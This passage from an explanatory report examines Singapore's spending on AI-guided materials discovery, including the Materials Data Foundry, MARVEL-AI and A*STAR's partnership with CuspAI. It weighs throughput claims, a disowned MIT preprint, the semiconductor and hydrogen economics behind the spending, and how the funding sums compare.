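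The figures imply that people make about three polymer samples and test at most 1.2 alloys a day. Those rates are believable for someone working by hand on one sample at a time, but researchers can work much faster without AI. The thin-film plates in the American NREL database hold about 35 compositions each, so 14 plates would cover more than 470. A bulk piece of metal is harder to make than a spot on a film and provides more information about strength, so the comparison depends on what kind of alloy sample MARVEL-AI makes.

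A lab's maximum daily output is also a poor guide to its output over a year. Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* says the A-Lab can make and test up to 200 samples a day, but the lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. If MARVEL-AI's average were also about a tenth of its maximum, it would make around eight polymer samples or test around 50 alloys a day. That would still be faster than working by hand, particularly for alloys.

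More importantly, neither figure measures progress towards a better material. The 470 alloys might include a record-breaking one or all be mediocre. The platform's software is supposed to learn from each experiment, but the speed-ups would be the same if it chose the samples at random. The speed-ups also don't account for how closely repeated samples agree or how long it takes to prepare the machines for a new kind of material.

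A faster machine elsewhere shows how loosely throughput and improvement are connected. According to MIT's *New system dramatically speeds the search for polymer materials*, an autonomous platform there can make and test 700 polymer blends a day, over nine times MARVEL-AI's figure for polymers. The best blend performed 18% better than any of its ingredients. That is a worthwhile gain from existing polymers, but it is nowhere near 700 times anything. (Mixing polymers that already exist is also easier than making new ones, so the two platforms' daily totals aren't directly comparable.)

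A*STAR could make its claim much more informative by giving an experienced metallurgist the same robots and goal as the software, then publishing how many alloys each had to try to reach that goal.

### The paper that MIT disowned

For a few months, there seemed to be good evidence that AI speeds up the whole process from idea to product. In November 2024, an MIT doctoral student in economics posted a preprint called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large company that gave an AI tool to about a thousand materials scientists, who then supposedly discovered 44% more materials.

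MIT disowned the paper on 16 May 2025. *Assuring an accurate research record* (MIT, 2025) states that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT had asked the preprint server to mark the paper as withdrawn. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists whom the student had thanked in a footnote, had reported their concerns to the university and now advised people not to rely on the findings in academic or public discussions.

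MIT cited student privacy and did not publish the outcome of its review, so outsiders can't tell exactly what was wrong. After this episode, the 44% figure is not evidence for or against AI helping companies discover materials, and neither is any forecast that depends on it.

The disowned paper claimed to measure the output of a whole company. The more reliable evidence measures narrower things. The benchmarks measure how many experiments a search takes, and the A-Lab's corrected results show how often a robot can make a chosen powder. Individual searches can also be impressive. One by Aspuru-Guzik and partners found at least 21 top-performing laser molecules in two months.

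### From a sample to something for sale

AI has shortened the planning. Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026), in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, connected a commercial AI agent to their database of computed crystals and a network of 17.4 billion possible reactions. They asked it for a cheap, non-toxic solar-cell material that nobody had tried in a cell. The agent rejected its first choice, SrSnS₂, because the best reaction for making it released only 0.006 eV per atom. At furnace temperatures, mixing entropy would outweigh that and probably produce a disordered alloy. The agent then chose Sr₂ZnP₂, a compound that chemists had made once, in 2011, with half of its zinc sites empty. The search took 4 minutes and 20 seconds, and the agent also wrote a plan for making the material.

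Discovery takes longer than 4 minutes because, as Pires and colleagues note in the same work, checking a synthesis takes a laboratory and often weeks of work. If planning used to take two weeks and the laboratory work six, an instant plan would cut the total from eight weeks to six. Someone also needs to review the plans critically. When the team ranked possible reactions only by how much energy they release, the ranking did worse than chance at picking the ingredients that chemists use, partly because it favoured reactive metals and other substances that nobody handles in air.

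*Inside a self driving lab for materials discovery* points out that making and testing devices after synthesis adds time to a cycle that researchers may already repeat tens or hundreds of times. The A-Lab has a small advantage because it makes several grams of each powder, enough to test in a device, while many thin-film laboratories produce far less. A pilot plant, however, needs kilograms of consistent material, and a recipe for a small crucible may give different results in a large furnace, where the middle heats more slowly than the edges.

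The AI-guided materials described so far are samples and test devices, not products. Even Lila Sciences' long-lived palladium oxide had run only in liquid acid. When such a material goes on sale, it may still be hard to tell how much time AI saved, because the company would have to reveal when the search began and how long its earlier products took to develop.

NTU's *Case Studies* describes a self-driving laboratory in Singapore that prints catalysts, tests them in membrane electrode assemblies and analyses what they produce. It credits the platform with speeding up catalyst discovery "by orders of magnitude" and allowing pilot-scale validation within weeks instead of years. Testing in realistic cells is an improvement on testing in liquid acid, but the description covers what the platform makes possible, not a catalyst that has reached a factory. CNA's *From lab breakthroughs to new businesses*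 (2026) reports that industry leaders still find it hard to turn such innovations into successful businesses.

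## Why is Singapore paying for this, and what else is it building?

Singapore has two economic reasons to pay for materials research. Chipmaking is one of its largest industries, and the country has little room to produce clean power. The Materials Data Foundry helps with both only indirectly, because Singapore's factories mostly make older types of chip and the government hasn't decided whether to use hydrogen for power. The government is putting fifteen times as much money into MARVEL-AI, a robotic platform with a more direct industrial purpose.

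Scientists' own interests also played a part. GovInsider's *Singapore sees a material science focus in the use of AI funds* reports that a third of the proposals in the first AI-for-Science round were in materials science. Three of the eight projects launched in June are also in that field, so the selection doesn't seem to have favoured it much.

### A chip industry built on older technology

Semiconductors contribute close to 6% of Singapore's gross domestic product and employ more than 35,000 people, according to *Singapore is now a key player in the global chip industry* (Yamada, 2026). That is under 1% of a workforce of roughly four million, so the industry's output per worker is high. Singapore makes about one in ten of the world's chips and a fifth of its chipmaking equipment.

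Tan See Leng, the minister for energy and industry, gave the same world shares in September and said manufacturing as a whole makes up around 20% of the economy. "We must not take this position for granted," he said, according to *Singapore launches national semicon brand initiative, inks R&D deals* (Oh, 2026).

Most of the 25 chip factories are currently booming because of legacy chips, which are made with older, cheaper processes. An AI data centre needs many of these chips to deliver power, regulate voltage and connect its hardware. Yamada notes that the most advanced chips, which do the AI calculations, come mostly from TSMC, Samsung and China's SMIC. Makers of those chips would be the first to need a transistor channel three atoms thick, and they do most of their advanced manufacturing outside Singapore.

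The government's priorities for chip research are closer to ATLANT 3D's planned equipment than to the Foundry's own targets. In September the government introduced SG Semiconductor, a national brand that will first promote public research in seven areas. Oh lists these as advanced packaging, silicon photonics, power electronics, gallium nitride radio-frequency chips, tiny piezoelectric machines, flat optics and circuit design. ATLANT 3D's equipment is also meant for packaging and photonics. The list does not include two-dimensional, topological or spintronic materials.

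The Foundry's electronics research may still be worth funding, even though any benefit to Singapore's factories is probably many years away. A country that waits for a new material to reach production has to buy the technology from whoever developed it, and a S$10 million grant is a cheap way to train a few people who understand it.

### Hydrogen-ready, but undecided

In *Speech by DPM Gan Kim Yong at the Committee of Supply Debate* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong called Singapore "alternative-energy disadvantaged", meaning that it lacks mature, easily deployable ways to cut emissions. The country reached its 2030 solar target of 2 gigawatts of peak capacity early and raised the target to 3 gigawatts. Gan listed low-carbon hydrogen, biomethane and, in the longer term, nuclear power among the options under study, and warned that not all would succeed.

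The government used to speak more hopefully about hydrogen. When it launched its national hydrogen strategy in October 2022, the country's energy regulator said hydrogen could supply up to half of Singapore's power needs by 2050 (EMA, *Singapore Launches National Hydrogen Strategy to Accelerate Transition to Net Zero Emissions*, 2022). In February 2026 a member of parliament asked when hydrogen would be competitive. Gan (2026) replied, in *Written reply to PQ on timeline of hydrogen-ready power plant adoption*, that it was not viable as a substitute for natural gas in the near term because of its high production and transport costs. The government would watch the market before deciding whether to adopt it.

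The two statements are compatible because 2050 is not the near term. Singapore is keeping the option open by building power plants that can burn natural gas now and could switch to hydrogen later. AsiaOne's *Tuas Power to build 670MW hydrogen-ready turbine by 2031* (2026) describes one. The authorities are also studying a 200-hectare site on Pulau Tekong, an island, that could house more such plants, according to CNA's *A Pulau Tekong site 40% the size of Sentosa could become an* (2026).

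A rough calculation shows why Singapore would have to import most of the fuel. If the 670-megawatt turbine turns 60% of the hydrogen's energy into electricity, it gets about 20 kWh from each kilogram and burns 33.5 tonnes an hour at full power. Making that much hydrogen would take about 1,640 megawatts, assuming electrolysers that meet the Foundry's voltage target and another 4 kWh per kilogram for pumps and other equipment. Solar panels in Singapore average about 14% of their peak output over a year, so the entire 2030 solar target would supply only a quarter of the electricity needed to fuel one turbine, and it would make far more sense to use that solar power directly.

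Singapore would therefore benefit from a better catalyst mainly as a buyer of cheaper hydrogen, or as the owner of a technology that other countries want. (Open data wouldn't rule out the second, because the universities could patent a catalyst before publishing its recipe.)

As a buyer, Singapore would gain little from the catalyst alone. At US$4.83 per kilogram, the price in the earlier electrolyser example, hydrogen fuel costs about 24 US cents for each kWh from the turbine. If natural gas costs 7 cents, the gap is 17 cents. Meeting the Foundry's target would cut the hydrogen cost by about 2 cents. Raising Singapore's carbon tax from S$45 a tonne to S$80, the top of the government's range for 2030, would add about 2 US cents to the cost of gas power. Together, these two changes would narrow the gap to about 13 cents, before the cost of shipping the hydrogen. Gan also said the tax might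 end up towards the lower end of the range, S$50, if global climate action slowed significantly.

At the opening of a hydrogen laboratory at the National University of Singapore, Tan See Leng said that using hydrogen cheaply and at scale would take "significant technological breakthroughs" (*Speech by 2M Tan See Leng at the Official Opening Ceremony*). That is a good reason to fund research, but the breakthroughs would have to make electricity and transport cheaper as well as improve catalysts.

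Singapore may start with ammonia, which is easier to ship than hydrogen. By November 2025 it was proceeding with engineering studies for a project to generate power from ammonia and use it as ship fuel, according to IPHE's *Singapore* (2025), a profile for an intergovernmental hydrogen partnership. Obstacles included uncertain demand from ships and electricity so expensive that suppliers might have to blend it with cheaper power.

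### MARVEL-AI and the route to industry

On 27 October 2026 Gan announced MARVEL-AI, which will use AI and robots to predict, make and test new materials. A*STAR leads it, with support from the trade ministry, two economic development agencies and the National Research Foundation. Loh Xian Jun, who also heads A*STAR's materials institute, is MARVEL-AI's executive director. Cher says it covers four classes of material with uses in semiconductors, manufacturing, energy and chemicals: metal alloys, polymers and organics, ceramics, and composites.

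The government's S$150 million is "initial funding" from its research plan for the years to 2030, according to Subhani (2026), in *Singapore unveils new initiatives to help companies harness AI*, so more may follow. (The two newspapers disagree about the name. Cher's version is Materials Accelerator for Research, Venture and Enterprise Launchpad, while Subhani's is Accelerating Advanced Materials Innovation through AI and Automation, which doesn't spell MARVEL.)

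MARVEL-AI and the Materials Data Foundry both use a closed loop of predictions and robotic experiments, and their materials partly overlap. The Foundry's protective coatings are alloys, and its catalysts are metal oxides, which are ceramics. Its two-dimensional semiconductors, however, do not fit neatly into any of MARVEL-AI's four classes.

The bigger difference is that the Foundry is mainly meant to produce a public record of 50,000 experiments, including the failures, while MARVEL-AI is meant to bring materials into industrial use. Subhani explains that a candidate material normally goes through repeated rounds of experiments, validation and process development as separate teams pass it from research to manufacturing. MARVEL-AI is supposed to connect those stages.

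These purposes conflict over whether to share data. A company that wants a tougher alloy for turbine blades will usually want to keep the recipe secret. It may not want to publish its failures either, since they would show competitors what it is working on and help them avoid the same mistakes. A university laboratory that wants to train general models would rather have both published. It makes sense for the government to fund both purposes, but MARVEL-AI's larger budget may not add anything to the open dataset.

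### CuspAI and the question of open data

A*STAR also has a five-year partnership with CuspAI, a British company that uses AI to design materials. They will start with semiconductors, carbon capture and advanced electronics, and later add other materials, including alloys and ceramics for extreme environments. CuspAI contributes the software, and A*STAR's materials institute makes and tests the candidate materials. In an undated announcement, A*STAR said the first discovery project was under way but did not report a finished material.

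The institute already has an autonomous laboratory for metal–organic frameworks, the porous crystals at the centre of the Nanyang and Kyoto project. A*STAR wants start-ups and multinationals to supply the research problems. Chad Edwards, CuspAI's chief executive, said the company's designs could now reach synthesis and testing "within months, not years", an estimate that doesn't include the time from testing to a finished product.

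CuspAI has raised more than $650 million, over 60 times the Materials Data Foundry's grant. Its investors include NVentures, Nvidia's venture-capital arm, and Temasek, Singapore's state-owned investment company, so the state has a stake in both proprietary and open materials research.

A*STAR did not say who would own the partnership's data or whether any of it would be public, which is normal for a commercial announcement. The partners could keep all of it private, leaving outside researchers with nothing. They could also publish results after a delay, or release general knowledge about a process but not the exact composition of a valuable material.

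If companies kept their best results and published the rest, a model using the public records would be trained on many failures and few excellent materials. Published papers have the opposite bias, since they report mostly successes. The public records would be more useful if the partners published every experiment on some materials and none on others, because each published set would then be complete.

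Commercial work can also coexist with open data. Many companies build private products on open calculations, and Kristin Persson, who founded the open Materials Project, advises CuspAI. Recipes are harder to share because they are often the valuable part.

There is no public sign of a formal link between the Materials Data Foundry and either MARVEL-AI or the CuspAI partnership. They do have some people and organisations in common. The National Research Foundation funds the Materials Data Foundry and supports MARVEL-AI, Loh runs both MARVEL-AI and the institute that works with CuspAI, and ATLANT 3D has signed memoranda with that institute and with Novoselov's. None of this means that the laboratories will share data. (CuspAI also calls its network of 48 partners the AI Materials Foundry, which is a separate venture despite the similar name.)

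A shared data format would be the cheapest way to connect them. MARVEL-AI would be an obvious early user of the open software the Foundry has promised. Even if its industrial results stayed private, A*STAR could share calibration runs and experiments on well-known materials. These have little commercial value but would show whether a recipe works on different machines.

### How the sums compare

The Foundry's grant is small beside Singapore's other spending on chips and clean energy. Semiconductor companies have committed more than S$500 million to research in the country, compared with more than S$400 million the industry spent between 2020 and 2025 (CNA, *Singapore semiconductor industry commits over S$500m to R&D*, 2026). The companies will spend the money over five years (Ng, *Semiconductor industry to spend S$500m on R&D projects over next 5 years*, 2026).

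For energy, the government launched the Decarbonisation Grand Challenge in March 2026. IPHE's *Singapore* puts its funding at S$800 million over five years, to cover laboratory research on hydrogen and other technologies as well as pilot projects.

| Funding | Amount | Who pays | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials Data Foundry grant | Close to S$10 million | Government | Three to five years |
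| AI-for-Science programme, including that grant | S$120 million | Government | Not stated |
| MARVEL-AI | S$150 million at first | Government | Not stated |
| Semiconductor research | Over S$500 million | Companies | Five years |
| Decarbonisation Grand Challenge | S$800 million | Government | Five years |

In October, the government set aside S$143 million for cleaner industrial technologies, including carbon capture and low-carbon hydrogen (Lim (2026), in *Industry decarbonisation*), and S$75 million for biomass, hydrogen and solar power (Lim (2026), in *S$75m set aside to advance biomass, hydrogen and solar energy solutions*). Both sums may already be included in the S$800 million. All these figures are commitments, except the S$400 million that companies have already spent.

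Other countries are spending too. Subhani names the United States, Britain, China, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland as competitors in advanced materials. The closest American counterpart to AI-for-Science is the Genesis Mission, which Donald Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order instructs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data, train foundation models on them, and use AI to direct experiments in robotic laboratories. The department has decades of data from its 17 national laboratories, including the one in Berkeley that houses the A-Lab. Singapore has no archive on that scale, which is an argument for funding robotic laboratories to produce a smaller, more consistent one.

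A more direct comparison is Toronto's Acceleration Consortium, which has C$200 million over seven years, or about C$29 million a year. If the Materials Data Foundry's grant lasts five years, it comes to S$2 million a year. Singapore is buying a share in an established Canadian effort for much less than it would probably need to build the same thing alone.

### Too few people and too few products

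The government's plans suggest that it sees a shortage of researchers who understand both AI and a laboratory science. AI-for-Science already aims to train such "bilingual" scientists. Cher reports that when Gan announced MARVEL-AI, he said, "We will also develop talent with capabilities spanning materials science, AI and automation."

The Materials Data Foundry can't train many people by itself. Its grant leaves about S$8.7 million after overheads. Half of that would support about nine researchers for five years at S$100,000 a year each. Joint PhD programmes with Toronto and exchanges with Imperial under the catalyst project would add some more. In a specialised field, even a few dozen people could make a difference if they stayed in Singapore.

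Keeping the commercial benefits in Singapore may be harder. Industry leaders told CNA that commercialising research is difficult, and the structure of the chip industry adds to that difficulty. Multinationals lead the sector, and a company that learns a new process in Singapore can use it in a factory elsewhere. Singapore founded its own chipmaker, Chartered Semiconductor, in 1987, the same year Taiwan founded TSMC, but Chartered is now part of the American company GlobalFoundries.

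Yeo Yee Chia, A*STAR's deputy chief executive for innovation and enterprise, is more optimistic. Yeo thinks the sector could become a national champion and expects smaller local firms to have a bigger role as chipmakers buy more of their supplies locally (Oh, 2026, *Singapore SMEs set for bigger role as chipmakers localise supply chains*). A*STAR is also deepening its ties with the multinationals. The largest of the deals announced in September was the fourth phase of its joint laboratory with Applied Materials, an American chip-equipment maker.

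Singapore's stated aim for energy materials is to fund the expensive stage between the laboratory and the factory. A*STAR has a S$62.5 million testbed on Jurong Island, the centre of Singapore's chemical industry, where companies can scale up low-carbon technologies. Of the S$143 million announced in October, S$100 million, ten times the Materials Data Foundry's grant, will help companies develop and test their own ideas. If the Foundry found a durable hydrogen catalyst, the catalyst's developers would need this kind of funding next.
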